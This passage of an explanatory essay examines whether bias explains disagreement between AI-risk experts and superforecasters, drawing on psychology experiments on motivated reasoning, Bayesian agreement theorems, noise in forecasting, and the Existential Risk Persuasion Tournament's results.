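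The introspection explanation had less support. Participants said they relied more on how people generally behave than on looking inward, even when judging themselves. Differences in how much they relied on introspection accounted for only about 1% of the variation in their blind spots. Mandel and colleagues therefore question whether the blind spot is really a mistake in judging one's own thinking. If participants are mostly drawing reasonable conclusions from the wording of a survey, the effect may matter little outside the laboratory.

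The prediction about the midpoint is weak evidence, though, because if people rate others as more biased for any reason, more of those ratings will tend to be above the midpoint. A more direct test would be to change the statement about people in general and check whether the gap changes. The 2002 surveys offer a hint, because the wording changed from "people" show each tendency in the first to "some people" do in the second, and the gap fell from 1.44 points to 0.80. But the second survey also asked about classmates instead of the average American, which could equally explain the fall.

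In the first of the 2002 surveys, students rated one of their parents about as favourably as themselves. Mandel and colleagues count this in favour of their explanation, since people know their parents well and needn't rely on a general statement about human beings. But students in the second survey rated themselves no less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long work will take. If they were repeating what they had read in the survey about people, they should have rated their classmates as more prone to these failings too. Pronin and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people notice these failings in themselves.

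The gap itself is well established. Mandel and colleagues report that Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) replicated effects from the 2002 paper in a series of preregistered experiments, for which researchers commit to a plan in advance. The dispute is about what causes the gap. The conversational explanation applies less to experiments in which people judge a particular opponent, which are closer to the arguments about AI.

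### How accusations of bias escalate a conflict

Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When Disagreement Gets Ugly*, found that people see those who disagree with them as biased, and that this perception helps explain why people treat their opponents more aggressively. In one of the experiments, described in Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases*, participants read a university president's explanation of her position on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. The researchers also varied how extreme her position was, but this had no significant effect.

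In the next experiment, participants imagined dealing with a US senator who opposed them on a policy they cared about. Some read a psychological profile that portrayed the senator as prone to bias, and others read one that portrayed the senator as objective. Nearly everyone preferred cooperation, such as listening carefully to each point. But participants who thought the senator was biased were more willing to compete, for instance by attacking the senator's credibility. In a further experiment, people saw an opponent who used such tactics as more biased and felt more inclined to respond aggressively.

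Kennedy and Pronin call the pattern in these results a "bias-perception conflict spiral". Each side thinks the other is biased and acts on that belief, which gives the other side more reason to think the same. For example, if a critic says an AI researcher belongs to an "apocalypse cult", the researcher might decide that arguing is useless and talk about the critic's investments instead. The critic would then have another reason to think the researcher unreasonable, and the two would find it harder to work together on a forecast. However, the experiments recorded what people said they would do about an imagined senator, and people who have to keep working with an opponent may behave better.

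### Are people right about other people's biases?

People can have a bias blind spot and still be right about how biased their opponents are. If someone rates their own bias at 4 and an opponent's at 6, the true figure might be 6 for both, which would mean the person is wrong only about themselves. It might instead be 4 for both, which would mean they are wrong only about the opponent, or both ratings might be correct. In a 2006 review, Pronin says that the gap sometimes comes mainly from people denying their own biases and sometimes from overestimating those of others, and lists what determines this as a question for future research. Ballantyne's advice to be less confident in our own controversial views requires only that people underestimate their own bias.

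To test whether people judge others' bias correctly, researchers need to know how biased those others are, and one way to know is to create the bias themselves. Pronin's 2009 chapter describes an experiment in which students in California read about proposals such as increasing the maximum cargo size at the Port of Los Angeles. The researchers had checked that the proposals had no obvious political slant, then attributed each one at random to the Democrats or the Republicans. The students' own party strongly influenced how they said they would vote. Observers saw more of this influence than the students did, and they were right that party loyalty had affected the students' answers.

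People can also be better at predicting others' behavior than their own. In one study, students were too optimistic about when they would finish their work but more accurate about when other students would finish theirs. In another, students overestimated how much they would give to charity but not how much their peers would.

But people sometimes see bias that isn't there, especially when they expect self-interest. According to the 2006 review, students' plans to donate blood didn't depend on whether they would be paid, but they assumed that payment would affect their peers. Students' views on a campus ban on beer kegs didn't depend on whether the ban would affect their social lives, but they expected other students' views to. Husbands and wives overestimated how much their spouses would claim credit for good outcomes and avoid blame for bad ones. People who explain an AI forecast by the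 forecaster's salary may therefore be overestimating its influence. These findings don't show that money has no effect, though, since planning to give blood is very different from running a company worth billions.

A person can also correctly detect a bias and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In the last experiment of the 2002 paper, 20 pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence. The experimenters randomly gave one student in each pair a high score and the other a low one. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid. These students generally thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion more than their own (4.30 against 3.57, on a scale from 1 to 7). They were right to suspect their partners, because the high scorers liked the test much better even though the scores were random.

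The high scorers were especially suspicious of the low scorers who called the test invalid. But the scores were made up, so the low scorers were right to doubt that theirs meant anything. Disappointment with their scores partly motivated their complaints, but anyone who dismissed the complaints for that reason would have been wrong about the test.

Disagreement itself makes these judgements less reliable. In the experiment with the university president, participants' own opinions influenced how biased they thought she was, so people on opposite sides judged the same woman differently. *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict* reports that people on opposite sides of debates about abortion and politics exaggerated how far apart they were. The more they assumed disagreement about values important to them, the less accurately they judged what their opponents thought. Such mistakes make it harder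 to explain why opponents believe what they do.

People can often be right when they accuse their opponents of bias without being good at detecting it. If 60 of 100 opponents are biased and someone calls all 100 biased, the accusation is true 60 times, but it doesn't help a listener tell which opponents are biased.

None of these experiments tested whether AI forecasters can tell which of their opponents are biased. Researchers could adapt the California experiment by showing forecasters the same argument about AI risk, attributing it at random to an AI company or a critic of the industry, and measuring how much the attribution changed their forecasts. Forecasters on the other side could then guess whose forecasts had changed most. This would test for bias about an argument's source, but not for bias from working at Anthropic for ten years or growing up watching films about killer robots,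 because researchers can't assign those experiences at random.

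## Can bias be told apart from honest disagreement?

Psychologists can create a bias in the laboratory and test whether observers notice it, but in a real dispute they can only watch how people respond to evidence. A biased person may respond the same way as an honest one. Researchers have argued about this problem since the 1970s, mostly in debates on motivated reasoning.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished between accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, whatever it is, and directional goals, where they want a particular answer. For example, a student who wants to believe that she will do well at university may remember more of her past successes than her failures, and may invent a theory about why people with her personality tend to succeed. She doesn't realise that she would have remembered different things if she had wanted to believe something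 else.

On this account, people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they can't, they accept the unwelcome conclusion. In one experiment, people read a detailed study of whether caffeine affected the progress of a serious disease. Those who had reason to dislike the result thought the study's methods were weaker than other readers did, but they still recognised which parts were strong. So a long and careful argument about AI doesn't show that its author had no preferred conclusion, since someone who had one would also try to argue well.

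Wanting to be accurate often reduces bias. People who expected to have to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions, ethnic stereotypes and starting figures. In a simulated murder trial, this worked only if people knew about the requirement before they saw the evidence. But Ziva Kunda noted that accuracy goals did not remove every bias, because people also need to know a better way to reason. Availability, which the science-fiction charge seems to depend on, was one of the biases that remained. A forecaster could sincerely want to be right about AI and still be misled by it.

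### When a motive and a prior look the same

Critics in the 1970s pointed out that they could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning without appealing to motives. For example, a 1965 study found that smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking. Perhaps the smokers didn't want to believe the report, or perhaps they already thought smoking was less dangerous than non-smokers did, which could be why they smoked.

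Kunda tried to rule out this second explanation by showing people an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the health risks as serious. Men showed no such difference, although they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. A woman who drinks a lot of coffee and feels well has some evidence that a man lacks, but she would have that evidence whether the article described the risks as serious or mild, so a motive explains the pattern better.

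Few studies have such good controls, and without them a difference in priors can look much like bias. Suppose two people read a study reporting that AI progress is slowing down. Before reading it, one thought a slowdown 90% likely and the other thought it 10% likely. Both believe that half of such studies are sound, that a sound study always gets the right answer and that an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. By Bayes' rule, the reader who expected a slowdown should now think the study 64% likely to be sound, and the other reader only 17%. They have judged the same study very differently, but neither has made a mistake or engaged in wishful thinking.

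The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that people who reject evidence of climate change may want it to be false, or may want the truth but trust different sources. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, made a similar criticism of the two standard kinds of experiment. In "outcome switching", researchers describe identical methods but change whether the result suits the reader's politics, which also changes how plausible the result seems to the reader. In "party cues", researchers attribute identical information to a friendly or an unfriendly source, which also changes how credible the source seems.

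The California experiment described earlier used party cues to study how students judged proposals about matters such as the Port of Los Angeles. A student who knew nothing about cargo limits might reasonably take their party's support as a sign that they would like the proposal. An AI version, with the same argument attributed at random to an AI company or one of its critics, would have the same weakness. A forecaster who gave the argument less weight when it came from the company might be prejudiced or might have good reason to distrust companies.

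Some psychologists think this objection goes too far. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto, 2019) defends a review of 51 experiments in which liberals and conservatives judged almost identical information that either supported or challenged their politics. The review included only experiments that asked people to judge the information itself, such as the quality of a study's methods. Bayes' rule allows a person's prior to affect what they believe after reading a study, but it doesn't specify how they should judge the study's quality. Ditto argues that there are independent standards for judging quality. People who judged evidence only by whether it agreed with them could never learn that they were wrong.

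This reply is only partly right, as the two readers of the AI study show. The reader who doubted the slowdown could reasonably think the study was probably unsound, but should still raise the probability of a slowdown from 10% to 25%, because the study might be sound. Dismissing the study and staying at 10% would be an error. Doubting unwelcome evidence is therefore a weak sign of bias, and leaving the estimate unchanged is a stronger one if the person agrees that the evidence might be sound.

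### Experiments that separate motives from priors

In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), Michael Thaler designed an experiment that made people's priors irrelevant. He recruited participants online in the United States and asked them to guess the answers to factual questions, such as the US murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. They had to choose a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. Each participant then saw a message saying either that the true answer was higher than their guess or that it was lower. The message came at random from True News, which was always right, or from Fake News, which was always wrong. The participants had to say how likely it was to have come from True News.

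Someone who answered honestly learns nothing about the source from this message. They thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below their guess, so "greater" is as likely to come from True News as from Fake News. This holds for both a Republican who guessed 70 murders per million people and a Democrat who guessed 45, because each guess already reflects what that person believed beforehand.

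But participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. On neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, participants' trust in the messages fell between these two levels. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got similar results.

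A gap of 9 points is moderate, but distortions of this size could add up. Suppose someone starts at 50% and thinks a welcome message is 54.5% likely to be true and an unwelcome one 45.5%. Either kind of message would raise their confidence in the answer they prefer to 54.5%. Ten such messages would raise it to 86%, although none of them contained any information. Thaler found a milder version of this effect, in which people who had seen the messages were more likely to move their guesses away from the average guess than towards it.

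Researchers could run the same experiment with questions about AI, for example by asking people to guess how a model scored on a test. But they would need to know which answer each person wanted. Thaler could assume that Republicans would prefer to hear that crime rose under Obama. A safety researcher might hope for a low score, because it would mean the danger is further off, or for a high one, because it would vindicate their warnings. An academic known for calling AI overhyped might want to be proved right and also want AI to cure diseases. If people on the same side wanted different answers, their biases could cancel out and the experiment would miss them.

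Thaler's messages are also unlike most information people meet outside a laboratory. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) used real arguments instead. Its test relies on the fact that the order of evidence makes no difference to a Bayesian's conclusions. A Bayesian who learns that their party supports a proposal and then reads an argument against it should end up with the same opinion as one who reads the argument first. If people look for excuses to dismiss arguments against their own side, the order will matter, because they can't do this until they know which side their party is on.

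In the first of two experiments, 1,500 Americans considered six recent state ballot proposals. Each had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show endorsements from either. An endorsement from a participant's own party raised their support by about 12 percentage points compared with one from the other party, an effect many people would call blind loyalty. But the endorsement had no more effect when shown before the arguments than after them, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an extra effect of even one point.

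The second experiment replaced the endorsements with a writing task. The researchers randomly assigned another 1,500 people to write an argument for or against a proposal. When people learned their side after reading the information, those arguing in favour ended up about 7 points more supportive than those arguing against. When they learned it beforehand, the difference was nearly 12 points. All of them had seen the same kind of information, so knowing their side in advance had apparently changed how they read it.

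Andrew Little and Salvatore Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than people think, and that it may arise mainly when people are arguing. Thaler found an effect of party without asking anyone to argue, but the topics were more divisive. Little and Nunnari had to choose proposals that weren't associated with either party, so the results of their first experiment may not apply to questions on which people already have strong loyalties.

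In the second experiment, participants became noticeably biased towards positions that they hadn't chosen and would defend only once, for a small bonus. This should worry people on either side who argue about AI in public, because company heads, campaigners and people who write books about AI usually know which side they will defend before they read a new paper. Little and Nunnari also found few differences between Democrats and Republicans, or between people with strong and weak party loyalties. If the same is true of AI, a forecaster on the other side who doesn't argue in public may deserve more trust than a prominent advocate on one's own side.

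### Should honest people end up agreeing?

A theorem suggests that the disagreement itself could be a sign that something is wrong. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people can't hold different probabilities for the same claim if they started with the same prior, both update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

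Suppose Maria and Tom both start at 50% on some claim. Each privately runs a test that comes out positive 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Maria's test is positive and Tom's is negative, so she announces 80% and he announces 20%. Each can work out the other's result from the number alone. The two results cancel out, so both return to 50%.

People who share their estimates can both become more confident instead of meeting in the middle. If both tests had been positive, Maria and Tom would each have announced 80%, then moved to 94% after learning that there were two positive results. Another person's estimate is evidence, so someone who hears it and doesn't change their own is treating the other person's evidence as worthless.

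People who disagree about AI have known one another's views for years. If they were like Maria and Tom, their forecasts should have converged by now. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue that most lasting disagreements are not honest. They think random influences on people's beliefs explain part of the disagreement, and that the rest comes from each person assuming they reason better than others. People criticise this assumption in others, so they are breaking a standard they claim to accept. Cowen and Hanson's "dishonest" people needn't be lying, because they may have deceived themselves.

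Cowen and Hanson's argument fits the research on the bias blind spot, in which most people rated themselves as less biased than average. But it gives neither side of the AI debate a reason to dismiss the other, because even if a disagreement shows that somebody has been irrational, it doesn't show who. The argument would support moving towards one's opponents' views, which is close to the conciliatory view in philosophy.

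The argument also assumes a common prior, which is hard to defend for AI. Maria and Tom agreed about how likely the claim was initially and how reliable the tests were, but forecasters may disagree about both. Some start from the history of past technologies and others from what they think intelligence can do, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which starting point to use. Cowen and Hanson reply that people should be suspicious of a prior they hold only because of accidents of birth or upbringing. That is a good reason for humility, but it doesn't give forecasters a common prior.

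People who start with different priors should come to agree as informative evidence accumulates, provided they agree about how likely each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis and none of them has ruled out any hypothesis completely. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz, shows that this may fail if people are unsure how to interpret the evidence. Two people can then see the same unlimited series of signals, update correctly every time and still disagree. Under some conditions, even a little uncertainty about what the signals mean is enough to cause this.

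### How one benchmark result can widen a disagreement

Suppose Forecaster A thinks there is a 50% chance of human-level AI within ten years, and Forecaster B thinks there is a 10% chance. An AI model then makes a big jump on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. A thinks such a jump has an 80% chance of happening if human-level AI is coming within ten years and a 40% chance if it isn't. B thinks the jump is equally likely either way, perhaps because companies train their models to do well on benchmarks.

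A started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. A thinks the jump is twice as likely if human-level AI is near as if it is not, so A's odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. B thinks the jump is equally likely either way, so B stays at 10%. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly, and the gap between them has grown from 40 percentage points to 57.

The table continues the example on the assumption that each new jump is independent evidence. It also includes a second version of B, who starts at 10% but interprets the jumps as A does.

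| Benchmark jumps so far | A | B, who thinks jumps mean nothing | B, if B interpreted jumps as A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 67% | 10% | 18% |
| 2 | 80% | 10% | 31% |
| 3 | 89% | 10% | 47% |
| 5 | 97% | 10% | 78% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 99% |

If A and B differ only in their priors, the gap first widens to just under 50 points and then closes. So a disagreement that grows after one or two pieces of evidence doesn't show that anyone is ignoring the evidence, even if both agree about what it means. If they interpret the jumps differently, the gap keeps growing until A is almost certain and B hasn't moved.

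To an outsider, A could easily look carried away by excitement, and B could look in denial. Either impression could be right, because a motive might have affected the probabilities they gave to the jump. Applying Bayes' rule wouldn't reveal this, since the rule takes those probabilities as given. The most useful question to ask B is why a jump would be just as likely if human-level AI were far away. B's answer, that companies train for the benchmarks, is a factual claim that A can check.

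It would also help to ask A and B, before the result came in, how they would interpret it. If B had agreed in advance that a jump would be impressive, and called it meaningless only after it happened, B would need to explain the change. A gives the absence of a jump a probability of 0.2 if human-level AI is near and 0.6 if it isn't, so A's estimate should fall from 50% to 25% if the jump doesn't come. A forecaster who raises their estimate after every success but never lowers it after a failure is making an error, and we can identify that error without knowing their motives.

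### Bias, noise and information in forecasting tournaments

Once the outcomes of forecasts are known, researchers can estimate how much of the error was bias. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, developed a statistical model for this called BIN. They applied it to the four-year series of forecasting tournaments, sponsored by the US intelligence community, that produced the superforecasters.

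A simplified example shows what the model has to separate. Suppose half the questions in a large set are about events with an 80% chance of happening, and half are about events with a 20% chance. Each forecast's error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Forecaster | Forecast when the chance is 80% | Forecast when the chance is 20% | Average squared error |
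|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Biased upwards | 100% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Noisy | 60% or 100%, at random | 0% or 40%, at random | 0.20 |
| Uninformed | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The biased forecaster and the noisy one have the same score, so we can't tell them apart by score alone, but their average forecasts differ. For events that happen half the time, the biased forecaster gives an average probability of 70% and the noisy one gives 50%. The uninformed forecaster also averages 50%, but gives that same answer to every question.

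The BIN model allows similar comparisons when the true chances are unknown. It treats a forecaster as someone who adds up many signals about an event, some relevant and some not. Bias is a shift that makes forecasts too high or too low on average. Information is the part of their variation that correlates with the outcome, and noise is the part unrelated to it.

The tournament organisers had improved accuracy by training people to reason about probability, putting them into teams designed to avoid groupthink, and identifying the best forecasters so they could work together. According to the blog Commoncog, all three methods were originally meant to reduce cognitive biases. But *Bias, Information, Noise* found that reducing noise played a "surprisingly consistent role" in all of them. Barbara Mellers and Ville Satopää, two of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that noise mattered much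 more than they had expected.

Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a summary of the results, attributes most of the known improvements to lower noise. Training reduced noise a little. Teamwork reduced it a lot, and also improved people's information on questions close to being settled and reduced their bias on more distant ones. Superforecasters outperformed ordinary forecasters for much the same reasons as teams did. So lower noise explains more of their advantage than either better information or lower bias.

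A bad forecast may come from noise rather than bias, since the same person might have judged the same facts differently on another day. Noise is also easier to remove than bias, because the errors of independent forecasters tend to cancel out when their forecasts are averaged. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging does little to correct a bias that everyone shares.

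Noise can produce a gap between large groups of concerned and sceptical forecasters. The errors within each group don't average out, because people are sorted into the groups by the forecasts they gave. Suppose everyone thought the risk of catastrophe was about 10%, and random influences led some to answer 2% and others 30%. Researchers would call the first group sceptical and the second concerned, and find a gap of 28 percentage points. If they asked the same people again a month later, most of the gap would disappear. A gap that survived repeated questioning would need another explanation, such as bias, different information or different priors. Differences of this kind do appear when AI forecasters explain their reasoning to one another.

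The BIN model can't be used to separate bias from honest disagreement about existential catastrophe, because it requires known outcomes. It could be useful for short-range AI questions that many people on both sides have answered. Even then, bias in forecasts about next year's benchmarks wouldn't prove that the same people's forecasts about the end of the century were biased.

### Is one side more biased than the other?

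Psychologists have spent decades on a similar question about American politics. Some hold that conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, others that both sides are about equally biased, and others that the problem lies with people at the two extremes. In the 51 experiments that Ditto defends, liberals and conservatives favoured information that suited them to about the same degree. Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied that researchers had chosen topics likely to produce equal bias, and that the experiments showed rational updating rather than bias. Ditto answered that most of the researchers hadn't been comparing the two sides, so they had little reason to choose topics that would make the sides look equal.

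Such arguments are hard to settle when each camp runs its own experiments. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought supporters of all three views together to design a test they could all accept, and a moderator from none of the camps analysed the data. The collaborators listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity. The only one nobody objected to was how far people change their minds when they see evidence.

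The researchers then wrote matching pairs of political claims. For example, they paired the claim that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents with the claim that state economies do better under Republican governors. Participants rated a claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, read evidence for it and rated it again. The evidence came from sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally, which reduces the problem with party cues.

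Across two studies with 6,181 Americans, most people moved towards the evidence. In the first study, on a scale from −100 to 100, liberals moved by 20.4 points on average and conservatives by 17.7. In the second, the figures were 14.7 and 12.8. People with more extreme politics also moved slightly less. But a typical difference in conservatism or extremism (one standard deviation) changed the movement by only about 1.5 points or less.

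The researchers agreed on these numbers but not on what they meant. Supporters of the first view could point out that conservatives were more rigid when the two sides differed significantly, and supporters of the second that the difference was close to zero. The researchers jointly advised psychologists to study when people become rigid instead of who is more rigid. This fits Little and Nunnari's finding that arguing mattered more than who was arguing.

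Concerned and sceptical forecasters don't correspond to liberals and conservatives, so these results can't show which group of forecasters is more biased. But they suggest that either group would need good evidence before claiming that its opponents are unusually rigid. People made similar claims about politics for decades, and a test that both camps in that debate had approved found a difference of only a point or two.

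A similar study of AI forecasters would need a different scale. Evidence that is twice as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't should move someone at 50% to 67%, someone at 1% only to 2%, and someone at 99% only to 99.5%. If the study measured updates in percentage points, the most sceptical and the most concerned forecasters would both look rigid even if they had updated perfectly.

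## How far apart are experts and superforecasters, and who has been right?

The largest direct comparison of the two groups is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, asked 169 people to forecast the dangers of AI, disease, nuclear war and climate change, and to try to persuade one another. The deadlines for some of their shorter-range forecasts have since passed, so we can also compare the two groups' accuracy.

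### The tournament and its results

Clancy (2024) reports in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that about half of the participants were superforecasters and half were domain experts, mostly from academic departments, research labs and think tanks. Eighty-eight superforecasters answered the main question about an AI catastrophe, so there were at most 81 experts across all subjects.

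Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members argued and revised again. Finally, everyone saw what the other groups had said and could change their forecasts one last time. Most people spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

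The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, so they promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They also paid people for predicting what other participants would forecast and for writing explanations that others found persuasive.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among experts, about eight times the 0.38% among superforecasters.

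We shouldn't read much into the exact figures. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that nobody knows how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events, and the wording of the questions can change the answers enormously. But both groups answered the same questions, so the difference between them still needs explaining.

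Experts and superforecasters differed most on AI in percentage points, but the gap wasn't unusual in proportion. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that experts gave a 0.55% chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 and superforecasters 0.074%, a ratio of about seven. Experts also gave a 10% chance that an engineered disease would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and superforecasters 4%. Individuals who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war too. Films about killer robots can't explain the gap on nuclear war, which is nearly the same in proportion as the gap on AI, even if they might explain the gap on AI itself.

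The two groups mostly agreed on questions with a long record, such as how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency and how much the climate will warm. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, observed that they disagreed about things that had never happened before. People can start from the same base rate when they share a record, but otherwise they must choose their own reference class, and two careful people may choose different ones.

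### Why did so few people change their minds?

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that bias may explain this. They write that the result would be puzzling if participants had been Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so on questions that would be resolved too late to embarrass them.

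People who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how much long-range AI risk other participants would forecast.

The pattern of extreme forecasts could arise without bias. Someone who expects AI to surpass human ability in a few decades, and to become dangerous only after that, will give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100.

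The overestimates of other people's forecasts are better evidence, because the organisers knew the actual forecasts and could score the guesses. But people with unusual views will make larger errors even if everyone is equally inclined to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the median forecast is 1%, and each participant guesses a figure halfway between their own forecast and that median. Someone whose own forecast is 0.1% guesses 0.55% and misses by less than half a percentage point, while someone whose forecast is 25% guesses 13% and misses by 12 points. The same arithmetic may help explain why the participants who were best at predicting others' answers also gave lower estimates of every risk.

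If people were searching for confirmation, the superforecasters presumably were too, since they didn't change their forecasts either. As the benchmark jumps example showed, Bayesians who interpret evidence differently can fail to converge even if they aren't searching for confirmation.

Several participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details of the question by then. Another had had many conversations that changed both people's minds, but perhaps none in a comment thread. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers had spread the attempts at persuasion over too many questions. They asked people to work on at least 15 of the 59, but he would have preferred to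 argue about a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

The failure to converge is weak evidence of bias, because four months of slow messages between near-strangers might not change many minds even if everyone were open to persuasion.

### What had happened by 2025

Many of the 59 questions covered several dates, which made 172 questions in all. By mid-2025, 38 of them had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. The AI questions were about scores on three benchmarks and the year AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

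For the AI questions, the table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual result. For the climate questions, it shows each group's median forecast for 2024.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome | Closer group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | occurred | experts |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | occurred | experts |
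| AI's score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% | occurred | experts |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | occurred | experts |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 | superforecasters |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 | superforecasters |

On average, experts had given a 24.6% probability to the AI progress that occurred, while superforecasters had given it 9.7%. The progress surprised both groups, but it surprised superforecasters more.

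The likelihood ratio, which is the probability experts gave a result divided by the probability superforecasters gave it, measures how strongly that result favours the experts' view of AI progress. It is 2.3 for the MATH result and about 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 for the other three. The same improvements in language models lie behind all four results, so they are far from independent, and we can't multiply the ratios to get odds of about 65 to 1 for the experts. If we count the results as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by perhaps somewhere between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. This is modest support for their view, but it can't show that superforecasters are generally worse at forecasting technology.

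Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

However, individual forecasters did not beat either of two very simple rules, predicting no change or continuing the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, as we would expect if a lot of individual error is noise. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

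The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A person could therefore get a good overall score by predicting little change. That is a useful skill, but recognising the rare case in which something is about to change quickly is a different one, and the dispute about AI is over whether it is such a case.

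The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Readers therefore can't use the superforecasters' record, including their errors about benchmarks, to defend or dismiss their 0.38% estimate.

Skill at short-range forecasting may still be relevant to judging long-range risk, despite the lack of a correlation. The participants were all fairly good forecasters, so their skill didn't vary much and was hard to compare with their views on risk. Thirty-eight questions on mixed subjects, only a few of them about AI, may also be too few to tell who understands AI best.

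### Is expecting little change a bias?

Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate about AI but more accurate about climate. Their forecast of the cost of hydrogen was off by $3 a kilogram, while the experts' was off by $4. For carbon capture, the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the true figure, and the experts' was 60 times.

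Either group's errors are easy to blame on bias now that the results are known, but these explanations would not have helped anyone in 2022 decide which group to believe about which technology. A critic who looked only at the AI results might say that superforecasters suffer from exponential blindness or normalcy bias, while one who looked only at hydrogen and carbon capture might accuse the experts of wishful thinking about green technology.

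The superforecasters were more cautious than the experts about both AI and climate technology, but they expected too little change in AI and too much in climate technology. Biased forecasters would have erred in the same direction in both fields, and the superforecasters didn't.

Caution of this kind can be the right policy for someone who can't tell which technologies will succeed. Suppose two of every ten new technologies take off. One forecaster gives each of the ten a 20% chance of taking off, and another gives each a 50% chance. Scored by squared error, as in the earlier example, the cautious forecaster averages 0.16 over all ten and the bolder one averages 0.25. But on the two that take off, the cautious forecaster's error is 0.64 and the bolder one's is still 0.25. Someone who looked only at those two would conclude that the cautious forecaster can't foresee change, even though the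 20% forecast matched the actual rate.

The cautious forecaster needs information that would distinguish the two successes from the eight failures. In the BIN model, this is a lack of information, not bias, so the remedy is to learn more about the technologies rather than to expect more change everywhere. A superforecaster who responded to the AI results by raising every forecast of technological change would have done even worse on hydrogen.

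Caution could still become a bias about AI in particular. A forecaster who has seen AI beat expectations several times and still underestimates it by the same amount can no longer justify the error by saying that technologies usually disappoint. Later surveys can test for this bias, but the tournament can't, because its participants made all these forecasts in 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

### Did the participants know too little about AI?

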